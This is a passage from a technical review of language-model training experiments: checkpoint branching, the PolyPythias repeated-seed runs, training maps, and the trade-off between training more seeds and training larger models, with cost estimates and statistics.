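Checkpoints from the constant phase therefore look somewhat worse than finished models would at the same point, and the finished models might rank in a different order. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) checked this for different warmup lengths by branching runs of a 100-million-parameter model at several points and lowering the learning rate. The ranking of warmup lengths mostly stayed the same, though the test used a single seed.

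Branching late in a long training run takes especially little compute compared with the run itself. *WSM* (2025) describes a test that branched from a 7-trillion-token checkpoint of Ling-lite, an open model. Each branch trained for another 100 billion tokens, using about 1.4% as much compute as the training before it, and the branches differed only in the shape of the decay. The best decay curve dropped steeply at first and then levelled off.

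### Hundred-step branches of OLMo 2

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, wanted to run ten experiments on training data in a single training run. One experiment added facts about fictional entities, and another added mathematical word problems. This saves nine runs, but only if the experiments do not affect each other, so the researchers used branches to check.

The researchers took the OLMo 2 model with 1.5 billion parameters at step 100,000 and trained it for 100 more steps with the saved optimizer state, replacing about 1% of the text with data from one experiment. They then measured the outcomes of all the experiments and repeated the process with the next experiment's data. Training on the word problems raised accuracy on the simplest problems by 45.4 percentage points and left the other outcomes roughly unchanged. In the same test, larger OLMo 2 models gained 18.2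 points at 7 billion parameters and 7.6 at 13 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model already solved about 80% of these problems, so it had less room to improve.

A test that finds no interactions is convincing only if it can detect them where they exist, so Bordt and Pawelczyk ran the same procedure on standard benchmarks, where they expected overlap. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. To see how much scores vary by chance, they also trained for 2,000 steps with no change to the data and measured the scores repeatedly.

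The full run of 100,000 steps took 15 days on eight H100s, or 2,880 H100-hours, which would cost about $8,900 at the 2026 rate of $3.10 per H100-hour. A 100-step branch takes a thousandth of that compute, a little under three H100-hours, and costs about $9.

They also used a branch to get a control for the full run. OLMo 2's cosine learning-rate schedule was planned for 4 trillion tokens, and they had enough compute for only 210 billion. After 90,000 steps of that schedule, the learning rate is still within 1% of its peak. In their own run, they followed the schedule up to that point and then lowered the rate to zero over 10,000 steps. For the control, they loaded the public checkpoint from step 90,000 and trained it on unaltered text with the same 10,000-step decay. This took about 290 H100-hours, a tenth of what a second full run would have used.

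### When does a run settle on its outcome?

Branches can also show how much the rest of a run still matters. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained an image classifier to step *k*, made two copies and trained both to the end on differently shuffled data. They then tested networks whose weights lie on the straight line between the two results, *W*₁ and *W*₂. If *E* is the error rate, the barrier between them is

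barrier = max over α of *E*(α*W*₁ + (1 − α)*W*₂) − ½[*E*(*W*₁) + *E*(*W*₂)]

with α running from 0 to 1. When the barrier is close to zero, the two networks are linearly mode connected: they lie in the same low-error region, with no ridge between them. The team treated a barrier below 2 percentage points as zero, and averaged over three initializations with three data orders each.

| Network | Image dataset | Barrier disappears at | Share of run |
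|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | Initialization | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

For every network except LeNet, copies that split at initialization ended up so far apart that networks with weights between theirs did no better than guessing. After the steps in the table, the shuffle no longer affected which region the network reached. Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which could have produced the same pattern. Frankle and colleagues tested this on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by training every copy for a full-length run after the split, and the results did not change.

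"Settled" has a narrow meaning here, since two networks in the same region can have equal error rates and still disagree on many individual images. Whether a network counts as settled can also depend on which images are used to measure error. The table uses test images, but on the training images Inception-v3 never settled within the range tested.

These are image classifiers, and the evidence for language models is more indirect. The developers of OLMo 2 trained several branches on different data orders in a late phase of training. According to *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), they merged several of these branches to make the final models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that averaging the weights of two networks does not raise the loss if no barrier separates them. The merged models work well, which suggests that branches this late in training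 stay in one region.

Finding the point where a run settles is expensive because the interesting splits come early. Training two copies of ResNet-20 that split at step 2,000 of 63,000 takes almost as much compute as two full runs. That is affordable for a network with 274,000 parameters, but for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, a single pair that split 3% of the way through training would take about 65,000 A100-hours, or $107,000.

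### What a branch inherits

A branch inherits all the training that came before it, so the pronoun experiment can't show what a model would be like if its training text had contained only feminine pronouns from the start. Each model had already trained on more than 230 billion tokens of ordinary text. Bordt and Pawelczyk had the same problem in one of their ten experiments, which tested whether a model can complete texts word for word when those exact texts were absent from its training data. The model had already trained on such texts before the checkpoint, and leaving them out for 100 steps made no real difference. For the same reason, a branch can't test the effect of the initial weights, or of an early event such as the formation of induction heads unless it starts so early that it needs almost as much compute as a full run.

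Late branches also train at a low learning rate. In Pythia's schedule, the last 7% of the steps account for only about 1.3% of the learning rate summed over the whole run. Strikingly, the pronouns still had a visible effect. Finding no effect would have been weak evidence that pronouns don't matter.

The timing did help the experiment in one way, because the altered text ran right up to the end of training and the models had no chance to forget it. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) resumed training OLMo-7B, an earlier OLMo model, from an intermediate checkpoint and inserted benchmark questions and answers four times each. Accuracy on those benchmarks rose by 17 points on average. After 25,000 further steps on ordinary text, 87% of the gain had disappeared, leaving about 2 points. The effect of feminine pronouns placed in the middle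 of training might fade similarly, and a branch from an earlier checkpoint could test that.

Biderman and colleagues made only one branch for each size and starting point, so each result is a single sample. The agreement between the four sizes is reassuring, but all four trained on the same text in the same order. Ten more branches of the 70-million-parameter model, each with the remaining text in a new order, would take about 360 A100-hours and cost about $590. They would show how much the result varies with the order of the text in the last 7% of training, but all ten would share the same first 133,000 steps. Varying those steps too would require new runs with new seeds.

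## PolyPythias: ten seeds at five sizes

Measuring how much training runs differ requires training a model to completion several times, each time with new initial weights and a new shuffle of the text. In 2025, EleutherAI and its university partners released PolyPythias, which repeats the Pythia training run nine more times at each of five small model sizes. A few teams had trained repeated runs before, but no earlier set combined many seeds, several sizes and public checkpoints from the whole of training.

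### Earlier repeats

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 copies of BERT, a Google model that fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. Thousands of papers had studied the one set of weights Google published, and it was unclear whether their findings held for BERT in general or only for that run. The new runs differed in initial weights and data order. On most benchmarks the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 copies, but it beat all of them at spotting duplicate questions and did worse than them at reading comprehension, perhaps partly because the training setups differed slightly.

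Each run took about 1,728 hours on Google's TPU v2 chips, or 43,200 hours for all 25. The team kept 28 intermediate checkpoints for five of the runs and only the final weights for the other twenty. It also published a statistical method, the Multi-Bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples of both the seeds and the test questions, with replacement, and computes the average score each time. The spread of these averages shows how much a result depends on the particular seeds and questions.

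Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2021) trained five copies each of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 Medium (355 million), saving 610 checkpoints per run. The files totaled 22 TB, too much to host cheaply, so the first public release included only a small subset, and the team offered to arrange delivery of the rest. CRFM's *Download Models* page links to checkpoints stored on Hugging Face in the same way as Pythia's.

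Several of the Stanford runs crashed because numbers inside the attention layers grew too large for 16-bit arithmetic. Even after fixing this, the team suspected that some finished runs had hidden flaws. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, later left out the medium-sized model with seed 21 because of an issue another user had raised in 2023. They also found one stray checkpoint, at step 256,000, in another medium-sized run. Someone who had studied only one of those two runs could easily have mistaken its fault for a fact about how language models train.

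The largest repeated runs are private. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, and saved 21 checkpoints per run. They kept the data order fixed and changed only the initial weights. Each run used 256 A100s for 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds, which is about 15,300 A100-hours, so the ten runs would cost about $251,000 at the 2026 rate. Benchmark scores varied little across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points on HellaSwag, which has 10,042 questions, and 2.15 on COPA, which has 100. Meta, where several of the team worked, did not release the models, so other researchers can't use them to study when changes happen during training.

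### The design

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, describe 45 new runs: nine new seeds at each of 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. With the original Pythia run at each size, that makes ten. Every run has checkpoints at the same 154 steps as Pythia, so the release adds 6,930 checkpoints. At two bytes per weight they take up about 2 TB, less than a tenth of the Stanford files.

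| Release | Parameters | Runs | Checkpoints per run | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | 110M | 25 | 28 plus the final one for five runs, 1 for the rest | Yes |
| Stanford GPT-2 | 124M, 355M | 10 | 610 | Yes, at first only in part |
| Madaan and colleagues | 7B | 10 | 21 | No |
| PolyPythias | 14M to 410M | 45, plus 5 from Pythia | 154 | Yes |

The runs use Pythia's settings and the standard Pile. Each new seed changes the initial weights and the text batches together. Van der Wal and colleagues refer to "batch composition" instead of "data order" because the training program shuffles whole documents and then packs them end to end into fixed-length sequences. A new shuffle puts different documents next to each other and cuts them in different places, so two seeds use the same documents but share almost no sequences. The team published the shuffled order for every seed, so the batches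 can be rebuilt.

Each seed changes both the initial weights and the data shuffle, so a difference between two seeds could come from either. EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* collection on Hugging Face includes six more runs at 160 million parameters that help separate the two effects. Three keep the original initial weights and change the shuffle, and three keep the original shuffle and change the initial weights. Comparing these with the original run and seeds 1 to 3 gives a first indication of whether the two interact, for example whether certain initial weights do badly only with a certain shuffle. A full test would combine each of the four sets of weights with each of the four shuffles, which takes sixteen runs. Ten of these exist, and the other six would cost about $10,100.

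At 14 and 31 million parameters, the collection lists a model labelled as deduplicated beside the nine new seeds, which all use the standard Pile. Anyone who needs ten matching runs at these sizes would have to check which data the tenth model was trained on.

### What the new seeds cost

The GPU-hours that Biderman and colleagues published for Pythia give a good estimate, since the new runs used the same code and settings.

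| Parameters | A100-hours per run | Nine more seeds | Cost at 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 510 | 4,590 | $7,500 |
| 160 million | 1,030 | 9,270 | $15,200 |
| 410 million | 2,540 | 22,860 | $37,500 |
| Total for these three sizes | | 36,720 | $60,200 |
| 2.8 billion (not trained) | 14,240 | 128,160 | $210,200 |
| 12 billion (not trained) | 72,300 | 650,700 | $1,067,000 |

Pythia's published training hours don't cover the two smallest sizes. If training time is proportional to parameter count, these sizes add about 3,000 A100-hours, bringing the total for all 45 runs to roughly 40,000. That is a little over half of what EleutherAI used to train the 12-billion-parameter model once. Training ten seeds of that model would take 723,000 A100-hours.

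van der Wal and colleagues say that limited compute kept them at 410 million parameters, and that they chose more seeds and closely spaced checkpoints over larger models. As a result, PolyPythias can't test the timing of the term-frequency effect, which appears only in larger models.

### Similar scores, different answers

For each size, the team compared the ten runs on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Average accuracy changed in nearly the same way in every run except two at 410 million parameters. It began to climb after about step 1,000, then fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410 million, most of all in the smallest models. Earlier work had attributed such a fall to a mismatch between a small model's narrow internal state and its large readout matrix. With ten runs per size, the fall is much less likely to be due to chance than it would be with one.

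The models agreed less on individual questions. Two models can both score 60% and still get different questions right, so the team used Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two sets of answers match beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The team compared each seed's answers with those of the original run using kappa, which is 1 when the answers are identical and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If each question has four options and the models choose each equally often, chance agreement is 25%, and a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to about 62% of questions.

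Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak occurs because all the models still fall back on the same wrong answers at step 1,000, not because they have learned the same things. As they learn more, they diverge. If someone uses a Pythia checkpoint to study which questions a model gets right, the results therefore depend partly on the seed, even though the overall score would hardly change with another.

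*Revealing Language Model Trajectories via Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) compares the differences between seeds with those between training steps and between model sizes. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much the probabilities two models assign to text differ, and it is zero when they are identical. Between 410-million-parameter models with different seeds, it averaged 0.11. Between checkpoints of a single model, it was 0.069 from step 10,000 to 11,000 and 0.023 from step 100,000 to 101,000. Between the 410-million-parameter model and larger ones, it was 0.28 for the 1.0-billion-parameter model and 1.7 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. A new seed changes the model's predictions several times as much as a thousand late training steps do, but less than a change of size does.

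The seed may hardly matter for broad descriptions of behaviour. Michaelov and colleagues used all the PolyPythias seeds to study how well simple word statistics, such as how often a word follows the previous few words, account for a model's predictions. The curves for different seeds were almost indistinguishable after the first ten steps. They also trained 18 small models, six seeds for each of three architectures. From step 80 on, the probabilities that any two of these models assigned to words correlated at 0.93 or more, even across architectures. Each model trained on only 2.1 billion tokens, which would take about seven A100-hours, or $12, at the speed of Pythia's 160-million-parameter run.

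Measures of gender bias varied much more between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this more to the benchmarks, which are small and contain poor questions, than to real differences between the models. CrowS-Pairs is one of these benchmarks, so the pronoun experiment's results on it need more caution than those on WinoBias.

### Do the same things happen at the same step?

PolyPythias trained classifiers to read seven kinds of information, such as parts of speech, names and sentiment, from the models' internal representations. It tracked how accurate the classifiers were, how compactly they could express what they read, and how far the directions they relied on rotated between consecutive checkpoints. All three measures followed similar paths at every size, with average correlations between sizes of 0.99 for accuracy, 0.98 for compactness and 0.94 for rotation. Most of the information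 became readable between steps 1,000 and 10,000.

High correlations are easier to get here than they seem. The team joined the curves for all seven tasks into one long series before correlating. If sentiment is harder to read than parts of speech at every size, that alone raises the correlation. Two curves that both rise and then level off will also correlate strongly, even when one rises several thousand steps later. The rotation measure also roughly follows the learning rate, which has the same schedule in every run. The results support using a small model to learn the general shape of a larger one's development, but they are weaker evidence about exact timing.

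To save compute, the team ran benchmarks only on the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 3,000 and then every 10,000 steps. If one seed learned something at step 4,000 and another at step 12,000, their benchmark results could look the same. The checkpoints in between are public, so testing them would require no new training.

### Training maps

The team also compared the runs by computing 14 statistics of the weights at every checkpoint, including their average size, their variance and the spread of the weight matrices' singular values. (A matrix's singular values show how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions.) Computing these statistics requires no text and no passes through the model. For the ten 410-million-parameter runs, the main burden is downloading about 1.3 TB of checkpoints.

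A hidden Markov model then sorted the checkpoints into stages. Such a model assumes that a run is in one of a few unobserved states at each checkpoint, that each state tends to produce its own range of statistics, and that a run moves between states with fixed probabilities. If *x*ₜ stands for the statistics at checkpoint *t* and *s*ₜ for the state, the probability of a whole run is

P(*x*, *s*) = P(*s*₁) P(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × ∏ P(*s*ₜ | *s*ₜ₋₁) P(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ), for *t* from 2 to the last checkpoint

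An algorithm adjusts the states and the probabilities until the observed statistics are as likely as possible. The team used five states at every size. Each run becomes a sequence of state labels, and its training map is a diagram of its moves between states.

In nearly all runs the map is a straight line through the five states. At 160 million parameters the moves come at about steps 2,000, 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000, and the seeds differ by less than 2,000 steps. At 410 million the timing varies much more. Even without the two exceptional runs, the first move comes at step 18,000 on average with a spread of 22,600 steps, and the next two vary by more than 20,000. This is the largest size with several seeds, and the least regular. The team fitted the states to all ten runs at that size, so the two exceptional runs may have distorted the states. Still, the variation is a reason not to assume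 that a change seen at step 65,000 in a much larger model would come at the same step with another seed.

The two exceptional runs are seeds 3 and 4. In both, the training loss spiked and accuracy dropped. Their maps are not straight lines because both runs entered the third state too early, never reached the fourth, jumped to the fifth and then fell back to earlier ones. The spread of singular values rose sharply during the jump, then collapsed along with performance. Two failures in ten runs is a rate of 20%, but with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

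### How much can two bad runs prove?

van der Wal and colleagues then asked whether a run's map explains how well the finished model performs. For each 410-million-parameter run, they counted the checkpoints in each state and used the five counts in a linear regression. The outcome was the model's final accuracy on four benchmarks, rescaled so that the ten seeds average zero with a standard deviation of one on each benchmark. They tried this with states fitted to the 410-million-parameter runs and with states fitted only to smaller models. The fit is measured by R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the regression accounts for.

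The states from the models with 31, 70 and 160 million parameters all gave an R² above 0.95. The team concluded that small models can help predict the performance of a larger one.

For each map, the paper lists ten figures, one per seed, which it calls regression coefficients. They are almost certainly the fitted scores, because a regression on five counts has no separate coefficient for each seed, and the ten figures add up to zero and their squares reproduce the reported R². For the 410-million-parameter map, seed 4 scores −2.80, seed 3 scores −0.57, and the other eight score between 0.29 and 0.49. Seed 4 accounts for about 80% of the variation.

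Suppose the regression had no map, only a label marking seed 4 as different. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the fitted scores, which are close to the real ones.

| Information given to the regression | R² |
|---|---|
| State counts, states fitted to 410M runs | 0.99 |
| State counts, states fitted to 31M or 70M runs | 0.97 |
| State counts, states fitted to 160M runs | 0.96 |
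| State counts, states fitted to 14M runs | 0.18 |
| A label for seed 4 | 0.89 |
| Separate labels for seeds 3 and 4 | 0.98 |

Knowing only which two runs failed explains the variation between runs as well as the maps from smaller models do. Differences among the eight normal runs make up about 2% of that variation, so a high R² is almost no evidence that the maps can rank them. The other sizes, which had no failed runs, also give little evidence that the maps can rank normal runs. At 160 million parameters, a model's own map gave an R² of 0.03. At 14 million it gave 0.75, but with ten seeds, four unrelated random numbers per seed would give 0.44 on average.

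"Predict" also overstates the result, because the team fitted the regression to the same ten outcomes it was meant to predict. A fairer test would fit the regression to nine seeds and predict the tenth, and all the data for that are public. Seed 4 would be the hardest to predict, because none of the other nine went nearly as badly.

The small models had no unstable runs, but states fitted to three of those sizes were still enough to separate the two failed runs at 410 million parameters from the rest, so there is a real link between sizes. It would be more useful if it worked early. The maps show seeds 3 and 4 leaving the usual path long before their scores get worse, but when the regression was given only the first part of each run, it failed until it had at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. By then 84% of a run's cost has been spent, and stopping a bad 410-million-parameter run saves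 about 410 A100-hours, or $670.

Researchers can also look for signs of failure in the loss, which training programs already record at every step and which spikes visibly in both failed runs. To show that training maps give an earlier or more reliable warning than the loss does, they would need more failed runs. At a rate of two failures in ten runs, getting ten more failures would take about 50 new runs at 410 million parameters, or 127,000 A100-hours ($208,000).

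## More seeds or a larger model: dividing a fixed budget

The 72,300 A100-hours used to train the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model would also be enough for 70 runs at 160 million parameters or 141 at 70 million. A team with this budget has to choose between one run of a more capable model and many runs of less capable models. The table shows what the budget allows at each size. The last two columns come from formulas explained below.

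| Parameters | Complete runs | Typical error in the estimated spread between runs | Chance of seeing an outcome that occurs in 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 141 | 6% | 99.9% |
| 160 million | 70 | 9% | 97% |
| 410 million | 28 | 14% | 76% |
| 1.0 billion | 14 | 20% | 51% |
| 1.4 billion | 10 | 24% | 40% |
| 2.8 billion | 5 | 35% | 23% |
| 6.9 billion | 2 | 71% | 10% |
| 12 billion | 1 | no estimate | 5% |

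### What a given number of runs can show

Suppose a team trains a model with *n* seeds and records one number for each run, such as the step at which an ability appears. If the standard deviation between runs is σ, the average of the *n* numbers has a standard error of σ/√*n*. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many runs.

The spread itself is harder to estimate. If the results are normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from *n* runs has a relative error of about 1/√(2(*n* − 1)), which is 24% at ten seeds and 50% at three. Published work often uses three seeds, which give an estimate less than half the true spread 22% of the time.

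Comparing two ways of training takes even more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs about 16(σ/δ)² runs of each kind. If δ equals σ, that means 32 runs in total, which is more than the whole budget allows at 410 million parameters.

Rare outcomes follow a different formula. If something happens in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

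1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An outcome that occurs in 5% of runs has a 60% chance of not appearing in any of ten seeds. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Estimating how often an outcome occurs takes more seeds than seeing it once. Van der Wal and colleagues found two failed seeds in ten, which leaves a range of 3% to 56% for the true failure rate. If the true rate were 3%, there would be a 1-in-40 chance of two or more failures in ten, and if it were 56%, there would be the same chance of two or fewer. If a team spent the whole budget on 28 more runs and ended up with eight failures in 38, the range would shrink to about 10% to 37%. The team still would not know whether one run in ten fails or one in three.

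### Abilities that some seeds acquire and others do not

A standard deviation is a poor summary if the runs fall into two groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues argue in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) that such a split explains many of the sudden jumps in ability that researchers see as models get larger. Graphs of ability against size usually show one run per size. If each run either learns a skill or fails to, and larger models just succeed more often, such a graph will show a jump wherever the plotted runs happen to switch from failure to success.

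The team tested this on two tasks small enough to repeat hundreds of times. In one, a model learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. In the other, it learned to count through sequences of up to 30 numbers and then had to count through 60. The team varied the number of layers and their width separately, and trained 200 seeds at every size for addition and 250 for counting. This comes to about 5,800 runs across the sizes listed in the paper. An addition run finishes within six hours on one A100 and a counting run within two, so the total is at most 22,800 A100-hours, less than a third of the compute for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia run.

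At many sizes, the addition models split into two clusters, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success. Over the same sizes, the share of runs that scored above 20% rose gradually, and the average score of those runs mostly did too. Successful runs first appeared in fairly small models, with three layers or two attention heads per layer, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Someone who trained only one model per size would probably have concluded that the skill needs a much larger model than it does.

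The result is also relevant to the dispute over whether abilities only seem to appear suddenly because scoring is all-or-nothing. The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer.

Repeating the experiment with full-sized language models would have taken too much compute, so the team started instead from Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with 500 million parameters. It replaced the model's last attention layer and readout with random weights, then continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. The team varied the share of questions and trained 80 copies on each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10%, some copies still scored near zero, while others reached 25%, the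 score for guessing, or better. With more than 20%, every copy reached roughly that level. The 1.5-billion-parameter version reached it with 10%.

This is weaker evidence about pretraining than the synthetic-task results are about those tasks, because all 80 copies inherited nearly the same trained weights. The clusters differed mainly in whether a copy had relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question. It is unknown whether 80 separate pretraining runs would split in the same way.

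A third experiment, on English grammar, shows that results from small models can be misleading even with many seeds. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 seeds per setting to turn statements into questions. The training examples fit both the correct rule, which moves the verb of the main clause, and an incorrect one, which moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence. They then used test sentences to determine which rule each model had learned. With three layers, the runs formed a single cluster at around 70% accuracy because the models applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. Training only the smaller model with 80 seeds would have given a precise estimate of its spread without revealing that the larger models split into two groups.

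It takes fewer runs to detect that only some seeds learn a skill than to estimate what fraction do. If 80% of runs learn the skill, all the runs will have the same result 52% of the time with three seeds and 11% of the time with ten. Pythia's term-frequency test had only one run at each size, so the difference between the models with 1.0 and 2.8 billion parameters could be partly due to chance, although this is less likely because the effect appears in all the larger models.

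### What carries over from small models

If small models develop in the same way as large ones, researchers can train many small models instead of a few large ones. The evidence for this similarity is mixed and depends on what researchers measure.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tracked how far apart the predictions of different seeds are during training. They used five of the PolyPythias seeds at each size, and 19 checkpoints per run. At each checkpoint they computed the Kullback-Leibler divergence between pairs of seeds, averaged over 4,662 tokens of text. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities that two seeds give to each possible next token *s* after the same text, the divergence is

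KL(*p*, *q*) = Σ *p*(*s*) log(*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*))

They found four phases:

| Steps | Difference between seeds | What the models are doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost constant | Giving every token about the same probability |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Learning how common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Starting to use the preceding text |
| From 2,000 | Falls slowly in larger models | Improving at using earlier parts of a long text |

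In the third phase, the seeds surprisingly move further from each other while each gets closer to the real distribution of text, since the loss falls throughout. They all learn to use context, but at first they learn different things about it.

Model size matters most in the last phase of training. In that phase, 410-million-parameter models trained from different seeds slowly become more similar again, while the smallest models hardly do and finish about as far apart as they started. A team that trained hundreds of 14-million-parameter models would correctly find that seeds never reconverge at that size, but would be wrong to extend the finding to a model thirty times larger. Even in larger models, seeds agree well on common words and function words such as "the", but much less on rare words, nouns and verbs.

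The exact steps deserve some caution because Pythia raises its learning rate from zero over the first 1,430 steps, which include the first two phases and most of the third. Fehlauer and colleagues note that this warmup may have affected the pattern. They also found the last two phases in the MultiBERTs, but they could not have seen the first two because those runs have no checkpoints between the start and step 20,000.

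Michaelov and colleagues give the best evidence that small models can stand in for large ones. They examined 1,418 checkpoints of models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on two different datasets. Besides transformers, the set included two other designs, Mamba and RWKV, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every earlier token. For each checkpoint, the team fitted a regression to the probabilities that the model gave to about 78,000 words in context:

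log *P*(word) ≈ *a* × log frequency + *b* × log 5-gram probability + *c* × similarity + constant

The 5-gram probability is how often the word follows the preceding four words in a large body of text, and similarity measures how close the word's meaning is to that of the words before it. In every model, the weight on frequency rose sharply, then fell while the weight on 5-grams rose, and then both levelled off. At their peak, the three measures accounted for 86% to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions.

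So the phases occur in the same order across an almost thousandfold range of model sizes, but their timing is less regular. Larger Pythia models generally went through them earlier than smaller ones, while the larger of the two GPT-2 models went through them later. The regression also explains least in the largest models late in training, where people would most like to extrapolate. It still accounts for at least half of the variation in those models, but its share falls further than in smaller models, just as the larger models' benchmark scores pull ahead. The variation that word statistics don't explain probably includes the abilities that only large models have.

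Does the choice of seed matter less in a large model? Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured disagreement as the drop in loss when several models' predictions are pooled, which is zero if the models agree. Across several families of models, it shrank with the number of parameters *N* as

disagreement ∝ *N*^(−γ), with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20

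If that trend holds, seeds of a 12-billion-parameter model would disagree 51% to 76% as much as seeds of a 410-million-parameter model, so size alone would not make repeated seeds unnecessary. However, the formula describes average predictions, not directly how much the timing of an ability varies.

### The case for one large run

Training a small model with many seeds gives sound statistics, but they may not apply to the larger model a study is meant to explain. A single run of that larger model gives direct evidence about it, but no measure of how typical the run is. Most teams that pretrain models use their compute for a larger model or something else rather than for more seeds. *SPICE* (2026), which tests a way of spreading training over many machines, uses one seed per setting because the team preferred to spend its budget on tuning. The paper cites a similar study in which the loss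 varied between four seeds with a standard deviation of up to 0.011. At that spread, two runs that differ only in seed would have losses more than 0.03 apart only about 5% of the time, so smaller gaps between methods may be due to the seed.

Training one run per setting is reasonable if the expected effects are large but can mislead if they are small, and a team with one run can't easily tell which case it is in. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained language models briefly on artificial strings of symbols before ordinary text. It used one run for most settings and three seeds for the most important one, at 3 billion parameters. Across those three seeds, the average benchmark score rose by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so one seed would have been enough. On a test of grammar, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have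 shown either a loss or a gain.

Some studies do repeat training runs above a billion parameters. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) describes such repeats as uncommon in comparisons of pretraining methods, but uses three seeds for nearly every setting at 360 million, 1.3 billion and 3.1 billion parameters. In one of the 1.3-billion settings, training diverged (broke down) with one of the three seeds. If the team had run only that seed, it might have blamed the method. Seeds can also matter in fine-tuning larger models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter model varied more between seeds than with any change to the data or recipe.

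The late checkpoints of a single run give some information about how much results vary between seeds. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters each, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that fluctuated more between the last few checkpoints of one run also varied more between these runs, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. A team with one large run can therefore find out which benchmarks are unreliable without training another model.

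This works for scores that fluctuate around a stable value. It would not reveal the kind of split that Zhao and colleagues found, because a run that has settled on the wrong grammatical rule will give the wrong answers at all of its last checkpoints. Late checkpoints also cannot show whether an ability would have appeared 20,000 steps earlier with another seed.

Heineman and colleagues also tested how well small models predict large ones, using models trained on 25 different datasets. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model (60 to 750 million parameters) also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model. How often it did depended heavily on the benchmark. Small models predicted the larger model's results more reliably on benchmarks where the datasets' scores differed widely compared with the noise between checkpoints (a correlation of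 0.79). Whether a small model is suitable therefore depends partly on what a team measures, and the team can check this before committing its budget.

### Would another seed have the same circuit?

Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that interpretability researchers usually want to draw conclusions about language models in general, and that a study of one model gives little basis for them. The least demanding test of whether a mechanism generalizes is to look for it in a copy of the model that differs only in its seed. If it is missing there, there is little reason to expect it in a different model.

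Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that fetch information from earlier tokens, are numbered arbitrarily within each layer, so head 3 in one seed has no special relation to head 3 in another. Deciding whether a mechanism carries over between seeds therefore requires other criteria. Trott proposes five ways in which two mechanisms can match: they can do the same job, form at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth in the network, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights. Only doing the same job is strictly necessary for calling them the same.

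Trott tried out two of these, timing and depth, on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. For a head *h* and a text of *n* tokens, the score is the average attention that each token pays to the one before it:

*R*ₕ = (1/(*n* − 1)) × Σ *A*ₕ(*i*, *i* − 1), for *i* from 2 to *n*

The test covered nine PolyPythias seeds at each of four sizes, 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. In nearly all of these models, strong heads of this kind appeared at about step 1,000. The average correlation between curves was 0.99 for seeds of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. The location of the heads was much less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter models, the strongest head was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. A researcher who had studied only one seed could have generalized correctly about the timing but not about the layer.

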